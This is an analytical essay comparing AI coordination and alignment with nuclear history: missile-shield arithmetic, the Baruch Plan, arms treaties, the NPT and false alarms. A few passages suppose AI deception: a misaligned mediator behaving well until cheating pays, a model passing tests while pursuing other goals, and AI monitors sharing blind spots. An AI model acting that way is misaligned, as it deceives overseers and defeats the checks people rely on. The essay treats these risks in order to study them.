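Help with coordination has to arrive before it is needed. Suppose AI that can broker a treaty is two years away, the negotiations would take three years, and dangerous AI is four years away. The treaty would be a year late. If researchers could build the treaty-brokering AI eighteen months sooner, the treaty would be six months early. Forethought therefore recommends speeding up these tools. It points out that one group can often do this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may require everyone's consent. But governments also have to use the tools, and Forethought expects diplomats to adopt them more slowly than businesses.

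Rivals must also trust the adviser. A government would suspect that a mediator built by its rival's leading company favoured that rival, perhaps in ways too subtle to detect. Forethought says that the highest-stakes uses require security and verifiable neutrality that are unattainable today. It also says that making a delegate serve its owner's real interests, rather than tell the owner what they want to hear, is an unsolved problem.

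Some rivals in the AI race may not need an AI to warn them of the danger. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions whether coordinating on AI is as hard as people assume, and points out that four of the people apparently swept along by the race themselves describe AI as a huge and imminent risk to humanity. An AI could help more by showing each of them that the others would stop too.

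The same tools can also help people coordinate against everyone else. Forethought warns that companies could use them to fix prices and small groups to plot coups. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers it a realistic possibility that AI will help armed groups find partners and combine their abilities in attacks that none could carry out alone. A device that makes promises credible also makes threats credible, so it could start a race to extort others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that competitors may adopt AI to gain an advantage over each other, which could make conflicts start faster and on a larger scale.

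Forethought still thinks the benefits of some of these tools outweigh the dangers, partly because the rest of society could use them to organise against the plotters. That is more plausible for a tool that helps the public deliberate openly than for one that lets a few people make secret, unbreakable deals.

### Does each have to wait for the other?

Rivals would find it easier to agree if they had an AI that both could trust to broker and police the deal. But developers need time to make an AI that trustworthy, and rivals need access to it to check that it can be trusted. A race leaves little time or access. The problem is therefore circular, and neither alignment nor coordination could begin if each required the other to be complete first.

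AI systems getting better at working together won't remove the circular dependence between coordination and alignment. *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* points out that an AI can manage copies of itself with ordinary checks because it is at least as smart as they are. Aligning a mind smarter than your own is a different problem. An AI that just follows instructions might build such a mind when told to, without caring what the new mind wanted.

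Alignment and coordination can both be useful before they are complete, so they can be developed in steps that each require only a little more trust than the last. Forethought suggests starting with AI arbitration of minor disputes, such as the temperature of an office, or having an AI arbitrate alongside a human, with only the human's decision counting, and then comparing the results. Today's systems are aligned well enough for many such jobs. An AI mediator with a good record might later help two laboratories agree to share their safety tests, and what they learned could make the next mediator more trustworthy.

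AI mediation could fail if AI becomes dangerous faster than people learn to trust it. A good record in small disputes may also be misleading, because a misaligned system could behave well until it had enough to gain by cheating. Using weaker systems for the important work would reduce that risk, and a mediator does not need to be superintelligent to find a deal that human diplomats have missed.

How much people need to trust an AI depends on its job. They can safely use a mediator they only partly trust, because they can read its proposals and reject them. They can't check an auditor's report this way if the secret data behind it is gone. Gradual progress therefore looks most promising for finding deals, but Forethought identifies monitoring as a bottleneck in international agreements. Before an AI auditor could help with monitoring, the rivals would have to agree on who runs it, what it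 may see and what happens if it reports a violation. This would require far less agreement than a treaty to stop the race, but people would have to negotiate it themselves.

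## Why did defences not remove the nuclear threat?

People have already looked for a technical substitute for agreement on nuclear weapons. A perfect missile shield would have made negotiation between rivals unnecessary, because a warhead that can't reach its target is harmless whatever its owner wants. Nullifying a threat means making a dangerous technology harmless by technical means like this, so that safety does not depend on anyone's restraint.

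The United States has tried to build a shield against nuclear missiles for about seventy years. According to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, the country has spent more than $500 billion on missile defences without showing that any of them could stop even one long-range missile in a real nuclear attack. Safety has therefore depended on countries restraining themselves because of treaties or fear.

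### The arithmetic of a shield

Suppose an attacker launches 1,000 warheads and each interceptor destroys its target 70 per cent of the time. If the defender fires four interceptors at each warhead, using 4,000 in total, the chance that all four miss is 0.3⁴, or 0.81 per cent, so about eight warheads get through.

In most kinds of war, a defence that stopped 99 per cent of an attack would be very effective. Even one that shot down a tenth of the bombers on every raid would leave the attacker with only about a third of them after ten raids. But a single nuclear warhead over a major American city could kill a million people, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). If a defence had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 1,000 warheads, independently of the others, the chance that it would stop them all is about 0.004 per cent.

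The odds are much better against a small attack. With 80 interceptors, the same defence would have an 85 per cent chance of stopping all the warheads in an attack of 20. In 2010 the head of the US Missile Defense Agency told Congress that the 30 interceptors then in service would very probably stop a single missile, and that the odds would start to fall only if an enemy launched more than seven at once. Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) infers that the agency planned to fire four interceptors at each missile. Each interceptor would then need a success rate of about 60 per cent for a 97.5 per cent chance of stopping one missile, and 75 per cent for the same chance of stopping all seven.

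All these figures are correct only if interceptors fail independently, and often they won't. If a radar loses track of a warhead, or a computer misclassifies it as debris, all four interceptors miss. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, allows for this by multiplying the chance that no such shared failure occurs by the chance that at least one interceptor then hits. Even a 5 per cent chance of a shared failure changes the result drastically.

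| Interceptors per warhead | Total fired | Warheads that get through, independent failures only | Warheads that get through, with a 5% chance of shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 335 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 90 | 136 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 8 | 58 |
| 6 | 6,000 | 0.7 | 51 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 0.07 | 50 |

After the fourth interceptor, the defender spends thousands more to save very few cities. About 50 warheads will get through no matter how many interceptors it buys.

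Interceptors do sometimes fail for a shared reason. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* describes a test that reportedly failed because of a battery problem apparently common to every interceptor of the two types then in use. Earlier, easier tests had not revealed it. In the 1991 Gulf War, badly built Iraqi missiles broke up and swerved by accident, and Wilkening puts the success rate of each American Patriot interceptor at between 9 and 25 per cent, possibly lower. At 25 per cent, four independent shots would all miss about a third of the time.

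The attacker can also use decoys. Space has no air to slow a light object, so a foil balloon travels alongside a warhead and can look much like it to radar and heat sensors. The attacker can even hide the warhead inside a balloon. If each of the 1,000 warheads has nine convincing decoys, the defender needs 40,000 interceptors to fire four at each object. With only 4,000, it can fire one at two-fifths of the objects, and about 720 warheads get through.

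Wilkening thought the United States might be able to keep ahead of the decoys and other tricks of poorer states such as North Korea, but probably not those of Russia or China. The interceptors that now defend the American mainland hit their targets in only 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024. The American Physical Society notes that the testers followed a script designed for success, and that any decoys were deliberately much brighter or dimmer than the warhead.

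### Why a shield can look like a threat

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were mutually vulnerable because each had a second-strike capability, meaning it could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other. Neither side could gain by attacking as long as both had this capability.

A missile shield can undermine deterrence even if it is far too small to stop a full attack. Suppose two states have 1,000 warheads each, and one of them builds a shield that can stop 100. If the other state attacks first, 900 warheads get through and the shield hardly matters. But if the shielded state attacks first and destroys 90 per cent of its rival's warheads on the ground, the shield can stop the 100 that remain. So the shield is most useful to a state that starts the war, even if the people who built it only wanted protection.

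A rival cannot be sure of the intentions of a state that builds defences. It therefore has a reason to build more warheads, and in a crisis it might launch them early for fear of losing them. The American Physical Society applies this reasoning to China, which a US first strike might leave with far fewer missiles than the United States plans to have interceptors. Military planners also have to look twenty years or more ahead, and they tend to assume the worst about what a rival's defences will be able to do by then. A defence against nuclear missiles can therefore start an arms race as soon as a rival hears of it, even though it protects people decisively only when it is nearly perfect.

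### From the treaty to the Golden Dome

The superpowers responded by agreeing to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each side two defensive sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and banned developing or testing defences based in space. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one site. With four interceptors fired at each warhead, 100 interceptors could engage only 25 warheads, and each side had thousands. The Soviet Union kept its site near Moscow, while the United States closed its site in North Dakota in 1976.

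The treaty was an achievement of coordination, since each government had to trust that leaving its people unprotected was safer than the alternative. But each side may have given up fairly little, because neither knew how to build a shield that would stop the other's missiles. The treaty is therefore weaker evidence that rivals would give up a technology that works and makes money.

Ronald Reagan disliked relying on the threat of retaliation. In a 1983 speech he asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and his government then set up the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars. Reagan acknowledged in the same speech that defences combined with offensive weapons could look like preparation for aggression.

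In 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, proposed a test for any such system. The system had to survive a direct attack, and expanding it had to cost less than adding the weapons needed to overcome it. Suppose again that the defender fires four interceptors at each warhead. The defender then needs four more interceptors for every warhead the attacker adds, so each interceptor has to cost less than a quarter as much as a warhead and its share of a missile. If each warhead comes with nine decoys that the defender can't tell from the real one, the defender needs forty interceptors, and each has to cost less than a fortieth as much as the warhead, its decoys and their share of a missile combined.

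Brilliant Pebbles, the programme's best-known proposal, would have put thousands of small interceptors in orbit. Its designers hoped to pass Nitze's test by hitting missiles while their engines were still burning. A missile at this stage is large, bright and easy to see, and has not yet released its warheads and decoys, so one hit might destroy ten warheads. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued that this would be cost-effective against the Soviet SS-18 missile, assuming that the interceptors had about 600 seconds before the missile finished releasing its warheads. But Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate that the SS-18's engines burn for only about 250 seconds, and that it would have released most of its warheads 100 seconds later.

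Those lost seconds increase the number of interceptors a defender needs. An interceptor that flies at 4 kilometres per second and has 160 seconds to reach a missile must start within 640 kilometres of it. Most interceptors in orbit will be over other parts of the Earth, so the defender needs many. Lair and colleagues estimate that it would take about 27,000 to keep one within reach of each missile in a Chinese field of 110 silos, if the missiles burn for 190 seconds and the defender takes 30 seconds to react. About a fifth of the interceptors would need replacing every year.

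If China shortened the burn to 100 seconds, the defender would need about 130,000 interceptors by the same formula. Richard Garwin, another physicist, argued in 1990 that such a missile would need to be only 5 per cent heavier than an ordinary one. A fairly small change by the attacker would therefore force the defender to build a fleet nearly five times as large.

Brilliant Pebbles also did badly on the other half of Nitze's test. A 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that small weapons launched from the ground could destroy undefended interceptors at about a fortieth of the interceptors' cost. Lair and colleagues think the anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have built cost much more than that. Even so, the attacker could choose between shooting at the interceptors, adding decoys and building faster missiles, and the defender would have to prepare for all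 three.

By the end of the 1980s the US government had scaled back its goal. The Congressional Budget Office said the first system would provide only "limited protection" against a large Soviet attack. The United States cancelled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993.

George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. *Defending America* (Trachtenberg, 2025) explains that Bush wanted a limited defence against states such as North Korea, and that later governments mostly kept to this. Russia and China had little reason to trust that the defence would stay limited, especially after Congress removed the word "limited" from the programme's legal aim in 2016. Russia has since announced a heavy missile that can carry many warheads and decoys, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone, all designed to get past American defences. China has built hundreds of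 new silos, though missile defence may be only part of the reason. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, still describes China's motives as uncertain.

Donald Trump returned to something like Reagan's ambition in January 2025, when he ordered a defence, now called the Golden Dome, against missiles of every kind from any enemy. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, Trump said it would cost $175 billion and take three years. The programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, has since raised the figure to $185 billion. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026) cites an estimate of $3.6 trillion for a more expansive one.

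CBO's version would include 7,800 armed satellites, which could engage about ten long-range missiles launched at nearly the same time, or about 780 satellites per missile. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports CBO's conclusion that a full-scale attack by Russia or China would still overwhelm the system.

Guetlein replies that outsiders are pricing the wrong design. In NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), he complains that they simply multiply the cost of an old system. He hopes that lasers and other new technology will make each interception much cheaper, though according to War on the Rocks, useful lasers will take decades to build, if they can be built at all. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* reports that Guetlein also says he will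 not build the space-based interceptors if they prove unaffordable.

Golden Dome's near-term goal is already much smaller than what Trump ordered. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* describes a first stage meant to deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on American leaders. A second stage, using technology that is not ready yet, would follow in 2035.

A partial shield may still be worth having. The analyst Tom Karako told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that an enemy could now do strategic damage to the United States with long-range missiles carrying ordinary explosives, perhaps without provoking nuclear retaliation. Stopping most of these missiles would help greatly, because the few that got through would not destroy whole cities. A partial shield could also stop a single missile launched by mistake. But it would not remove the threat from Russia's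 and China's nuclear arsenals.

### Safer bombs

Engineers had more success making the bombs themselves safer. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One completed most of the steps towards detonation, and a single switch prevented it from exploding. American designers later added switches that stay open unless the bomb moves as it would in a real attack, components that fail safely in a fire, and explosives that are very hard to set off by accident. They also fitted coded locks, called permissive action links, so that a soldier or thief without the code could not arm the weapon.

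These devices make a weapon more reliable, meaning that it explodes when, and only when, its owner orders it to. They do not stop the owner from giving that order, so a president with the codes can start a nuclear war as easily with a locked bomb as with an unlocked one. Safer bombs might also encourage governments to keep more of them ready for use, much as safety research can encourage states to use a risky AI.

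Governments didn't need a treaty to adopt safety devices such as weapon locks, because a country that prevents accidents with its own bombs protects its own people first. Some officers disliked the locks because a faulty one might disable a weapon in wartime. But a government could decide to accept that risk regardless of what its rivals had done, which is rarely true of disarmament.

### Is alignment more like a lock or a shield?

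An aligned AI is like a bomb with good safety devices, since it does what its operators intend and does not go off by itself. Developers have their own reasons to want alignment. But alignment does not prevent deliberate misuse, which was the point of Casper's nuclear comparison.

Alignment may be harder than the comparison with a bomb's lock suggests. Researchers understand much less about what goes on inside an AI model than designers know about the parts of a bomb. And unlike a bomb, which does not look for a way around its lock, a capable model might learn to pass researchers' tests while pursuing something else.

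Alignment is more like missile defence when people hope to use aligned AI systems to stop misaligned ones. As with interceptors, adding layers of defence helps much less if the layers tend to fail together. Layers that are copies of one model, or that were trained on similar data, may share a blind spot that another copy won't fix. An attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. This is a reason to build the layers differently from one another, and to be suspicious of any estimate that simply multiplies their failure rates.

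But the long failure of missile defence is poor evidence that researchers will fail to align AI. A shield has to stop a missile that is still deadly, while the enemy's engineers work on ways to get past it. Alignment changes the dangerous system itself, and its builders usually want the change to succeed.

This advantage applies only to systems whose developers use the method, and a careless rival's AI would still make a defence or an agreement necessary. The nuclear record is therefore more relevant to the adoption and aftermath readings than to the discovery reading. It shows how badly a defence can perform against a determined opponent, but not how hard it is to make one's own technology work as intended.

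### Was it deterrence that kept the peace?

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war largely because each expected the other to destroy it in return. A state that can retaliate doesn't need its rival to promise not to attack. The threat of retaliation makes an attack unprofitable, much as a regulator's fine makes racing unprofitable for an AI developer, but it requires no regulator or negotiation. The failure of defences therefore doesn't mean that agreements prevented a nuclear war.

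If this is right, the nuclear record gives less support to the idea that rivals must first learn to cooperate, because two governments that distrusted each other completely could still have held back out of self-interest. War on the Rocks, by contrast, calls arms control agreements the only approach that has succeeded in reducing the nuclear threat to the United States.

Deterrence may explain why neither superpower attacked, while agreements may have made the standoff less dangerous. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped deterrence work by reassuring each side that its missiles would still get through. The effects of deterrence and agreement are therefore hard to separate, and there was no Cold War without treaties to use as a comparison.

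Seventy years without a nuclear war also doesn't prove that deterrence was safe. If the chance of war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had about an even chance of avoiding one for that long. Deterrence discourages leaders from choosing to attack, but it does much less to prevent a war started by a false alarm or a faulty computer. It can make these errors more dangerous by giving leaders a reason to keep their missiles ready to launch within minutes.

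Deterrence does not prevent all deliberate aggression either. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States could not credibly risk its own destruction over a war that did not threaten its survival.

Advanced AI might eventually do what the Strategic Defense Initiative could not, by finding a rival's submarines or disabling its missiles before launch. Goldstein and Salib are unsure that it could, because submarines are hard to hear through churning seawater and much of the technology in nuclear weapons is too simple to hack. But they expect a country that feared losing its deterrent might let more people order a launch, or build a system that launches automatically unless somebody keeps telling it not to. Either step would make an accidental war more likely, and a frightened government might take one before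 anyone knew whether the AI could disarm it.

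## How much did nuclear agreements achieve?

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to hand them over to an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the offer, and both countries built tens of thousands of warheads. They also signed a series of much more limited agreements. The world now has less than a fifth as many warheads as in the mid-1980s, and only nine countries own any. The agreements deserve some of the credit, but governments had other reasons to hold back, and it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

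### The offer to give up the bomb

The American offer began as a report by consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the consultants did not think inspections alone could control national nuclear programmes. They wanted a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and carry out every activity that could help somebody make a bomb. Countries could still run nuclear power stations under its supervision.

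The consultants also planned for failure. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed, no country would hold far more of them than its rivals. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, this would raise the payoff for a player who is careful while the other races.

Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, made it harsher. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including a nuclear attack, and no country could use its UN Security Council veto to escape it. Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) calls the plan revolutionary, but the Soviet Union had several reasons to dislike it.

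One problem was the order of the steps. The Soviet Union would first have to submit to a survey of its uranium and other resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end and could keep making them in the meantime. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States would have lost little by walking away after the survey.

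A survey would also have revealed targets for American bombers. The worry had some basis, since several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. The Soviet government also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any international authority.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet Union proposed that all countries destroy their nuclear weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, at a time when only the United States had any. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. So each government was asking the other to give up its advantage first. In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal.

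Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce it. By August 1945, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspections. Many American officials saw little need to compromise because they expected their monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Two government science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

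Clearer thinking in Washington would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think that would have taken a far more drastic change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of equal strength, which could have found a symmetrical bargain more easily. They also warn against concluding too much from a single case, especially one in which historians know much less about the Soviet side.

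The Baruch Plan is the closest governments have come to coordinating before a dangerous technology spread. Its failure is a bad sign for anyone who hopes to do the same again. But the United States was asking the Soviet Union to stay weaker for years in exchange for a promise. The superpowers agreed to limit their long-range weapons after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, when neither had to accept permanent inferiority to sign.

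### What the treaties limited

The superpowers' arsenals grew from fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. The main agreements that followed were all narrower than Baruch's plan. Those of the 1960s and 1970s let the parties keep the nuclear weapons they already had, and the superpowers first agreed to cuts in 1987.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|
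| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Each country's own instruments |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | International inspectors |
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites |
| INF Treaty (1987) | All American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and on-site inspections |
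| START I (1991) | 6,000 long-range warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers on each side | Satellites, exchanges of data and on-site inspections |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side | The same methods |

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union hoped to ban all nuclear tests in 1963, but they could not agree on how to check for underground ones, which can look like earthquakes from far away. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to investigate suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty they signed therefore banned only the other kinds of test, which each government could watch for without entering another's territory.

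The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout. It did much less to slow the development of weapons, since the superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China did not sign and tested in the open air for years afterward.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two groups. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China may keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, but must pursue disarmament. All the other members promise never to acquire any, and in return get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody has diverted uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to make bombs.

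At first, inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret weapons programme, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Many countries have since given the agency wider powers. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea left the treaty before testing a bomb, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

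The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, led to the treaty on missile defences and a separate five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But satellites couldn't show how many warheads were inside a missile. A country with 1,000 single-warhead missiles could put five warheads on each and have 5,000 without building a new launcher. Both superpowers did put several warheads on their missiles, so the freeze stopped the build-up of launchers while the build-up of warheads sped up. They signed a second agreement in 1979, but the US Senate never approved it.

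ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, concedes in *Cold War to Code War* that SALT did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals, but argues that it helped bring about later treaties that did. This is plausible, because the talks gave the two governments practice in defining and counting weapons together. But it is hard to prove, because the next major success came fifteen years later, when the Soviet Union had a very different leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

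Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. It abolished a class of missiles, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. The Soviet Union had once rejected inspections as an excuse for spying, but under the treaty inspectors watched missiles being cut up or blown up, and each side stationed monitors outside one of the other's missile factories. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

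The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, then cut long-range weapons, which SALT had only capped. New START set lower limits, but the Nobel Laureate Assembly's *Primer on Nuclear Declaration* points out that it did not cover short-range battlefield weapons, long-range missiles and bombers outside active service, or missile defence. None of these treaties required either side to destroy a warhead. They required the two sides to limit or destroy missiles and bombers, which are far easier to see than the warheads they carry. Each side could put the warheads in storage.

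### Fewer warheads and fewer owners

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Four countries had tested them when he spoke, and nine have them now. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up those they inherited from the Soviet Union. In Project Syndicate's *Is Nuclear Proliferation Back?*, the political scientist Joseph Nye takes the gap between Kennedy's warning and the outcome as evidence that nonproliferation works when governments give it priority.

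The gap between the 25 nuclear powers Kennedy warned of and today's nine is a poor measure of success. Kennedy was describing a possibility while trying to win support for a test ban, and he may have been wrong about how many countries would want a bomb. If only twelve would ever have built one, nonproliferation prevented three at most, not sixteen.

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that 12,187 remained in January 2026, a drop of more than 80 per cent. The total is still falling only because governments are dismantling retired warheads. The number in military stockpiles for potential use has started to rise, reaching about 9,745 in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

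The timing of changes in warhead numbers casts doubt on how much the treaties achieved. There were about 40,000 warheads in 1968, when governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and promised to pursue disarmament. The number rose by about 30,000 over the next two decades, despite the test ban and SALT. Most of the decline came after Washington and Moscow had stopped regarding each other as mortal enemies.

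Some cuts in nuclear weapons needed no treaty. The American stockpile was largest in 1967, at about 31,000 warheads, and shrank by roughly a quarter over the next twenty years as the armed forces replaced old weapons with fewer, more accurate ones. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and foreign bases, and asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar cuts within nine days. The two countries signed no agreement, and neither could inspect the other's cuts.

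These cuts were still coordination, in the sense that each leader acted partly because he expected the other to follow. But this kind of coordination is easiest when the weapons have lost much of their purpose. By late 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart, and both governments were more afraid of losing track of its weapons than of each other.

### Would countries have held back anyway?

Comparing members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with countries outside it can overstate the treaty's effect, because countries that don't want a bomb have less reason to stay out. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 90 have no interest in a bomb and join the treaty. The other ten stay out to keep the option open, and five of them build a bomb. Half of the non-members then have a bomb and none of the members do, even though the treaty hasn't changed any country's behaviour.

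CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* distinguishes three kinds of members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Some never wanted nuclear weapons and lose nothing by joining. Others would have built them, but join because of pressure from allies or the promise of civilian technology, and are then held back by inspections and the threat of sanctions. In the third kind, one government joins and a later one wants nuclear weapons, but leaving the treaty would reveal its plans. The treaty makes a difference in the last two cases, but nobody can reliably tell them from the first, because a government that wants a bomb has a strong incentive to hide it.

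Researchers have tried to address this problem statistically. Of the 13 studies the CSIS article covers, six found less proliferation among the treaty's members, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Nuclear programmes are secret and few countries have ever built a bomb, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's conclusion.

The most careful attempt is a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, based on factors such as its rivalries. They then compared members with non-members that were very similar in these respects. They estimated that, among countries at risk of seeking nuclear weapons, a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member. At those rates, about half of the non-members would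 seek nuclear weapons within ten years, compared with about 11 per cent of the members.

This is a large effect, but matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe. If governments that joined were secretly less interested in a bomb than similar governments that stayed out, the treaty would look more effective than it was. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. The CSIS article describes their evidence as strong, but suggests that probably no statistical method can settle the question, because nobody assigned countries to the treaty at random.

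This kind of comparison could also underestimate the treaty. A country that has not joined might still forgo nuclear weapons because its neighbours have joined and let in inspectors. It then counts as an outsider without a bomb, which makes the treaty look less useful. An agreement should provide this kind of reassurance in a stag hunt, where each country would rather go without nuclear weapons if it could be sure that the others would too.

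In individual cases, the causes are hard to separate. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s because it feared that the United States would stop protecting it. The United States threatened to do that if the programme continued, and South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. The American promise of protection reduced South Korea's need for a bomb, and the United States could threaten to withdraw it to stop South Korea from building one. The treaty set out specific commitments that South Korea could make and inspectors could check, but without the alliance those commitments might have had little effect.

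The great powers did not consistently push other countries to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger at first told Japan privately that the United States did not want it to ratify, because uncertainty about Japan's intentions might worry China. He changed his advice after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The United States and Canada also began threatening to withhold nuclear technology from countries that would not join. Some of the effect that people credit to the treaty therefore came from two suppliers pressuring their customers.

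Even without allies or inspectors, cost may have deterred some countries from building nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's first bomb programme cost more than the American one, by one historian's estimate, and smaller countries had less to spend. Sweden spent years on nuclear weapons research before deciding in the 1960s that spending the money elsewhere would do more for its defence. But cost did not stop Pakistan or North Korea, and it does not explain why rich countries with large nuclear industries, such as Germany and Japan, have not built a bomb.

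The treaty was still of some use, because it set a date after which no new country could become a legitimate nuclear power and made a secret programme much harder to explain. But its effect is probably strongest on undecided governments and weakest on those most determined to have a bomb.

### The rule against using them

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation explains why the superpowers did not use them on each other, but not why they held back against enemies without nuclear weapons. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using them, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan without using them.

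In his 2005 Nobel Prize lecture, the economist Thomas Schelling attributed much of this restraint to a taboo. A small nuclear weapon might do no more damage than a large conventional bombardment, but people everywhere treat the two as different in kind. This gives governments a clear line, and all of them know where the others think it is. A limit of a few small nuclear weapons would be much less stable than a limit of none. In 1953 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to end the taboo because it made nuclear weapons harder to use, which suggests it was already a constraint.

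Governments built up the taboo against using nuclear weapons without negotiating it, which shows that they can coordinate without an agreement. The taboo needs no inspectors, because nobody could overlook a nuclear attack. Treaties may still have strengthened it. Schelling thought that if nearly every country ratified a complete ban on nuclear tests, the ban would reinforce the convention against using the weapons, even though it would nominally be only about testing.

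A sceptic could reply that nuclear weapons were not much use in these wars. Vietnam had few suitable targets, and an attack might have drawn in China or the Soviet Union. A government that holds back for such reasons may still call its decision moral. The taboo is also untested in the hardest case, when a nuclear power is about to lose a war for its own survival.

### Good management or good luck?

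The world may have got through the nuclear age so far because governments learned to manage the danger, with help from deterrence, treaties and the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Or governments may have run a serious risk of catastrophe and been lucky. The near misses are the best evidence on which explanation is right, although people with opposite views often cite the same ones.

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because somebody had fed a training exercise into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off and bomber crews prepared to follow. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

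The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, less than a month after it had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board. A new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He thought it odd that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

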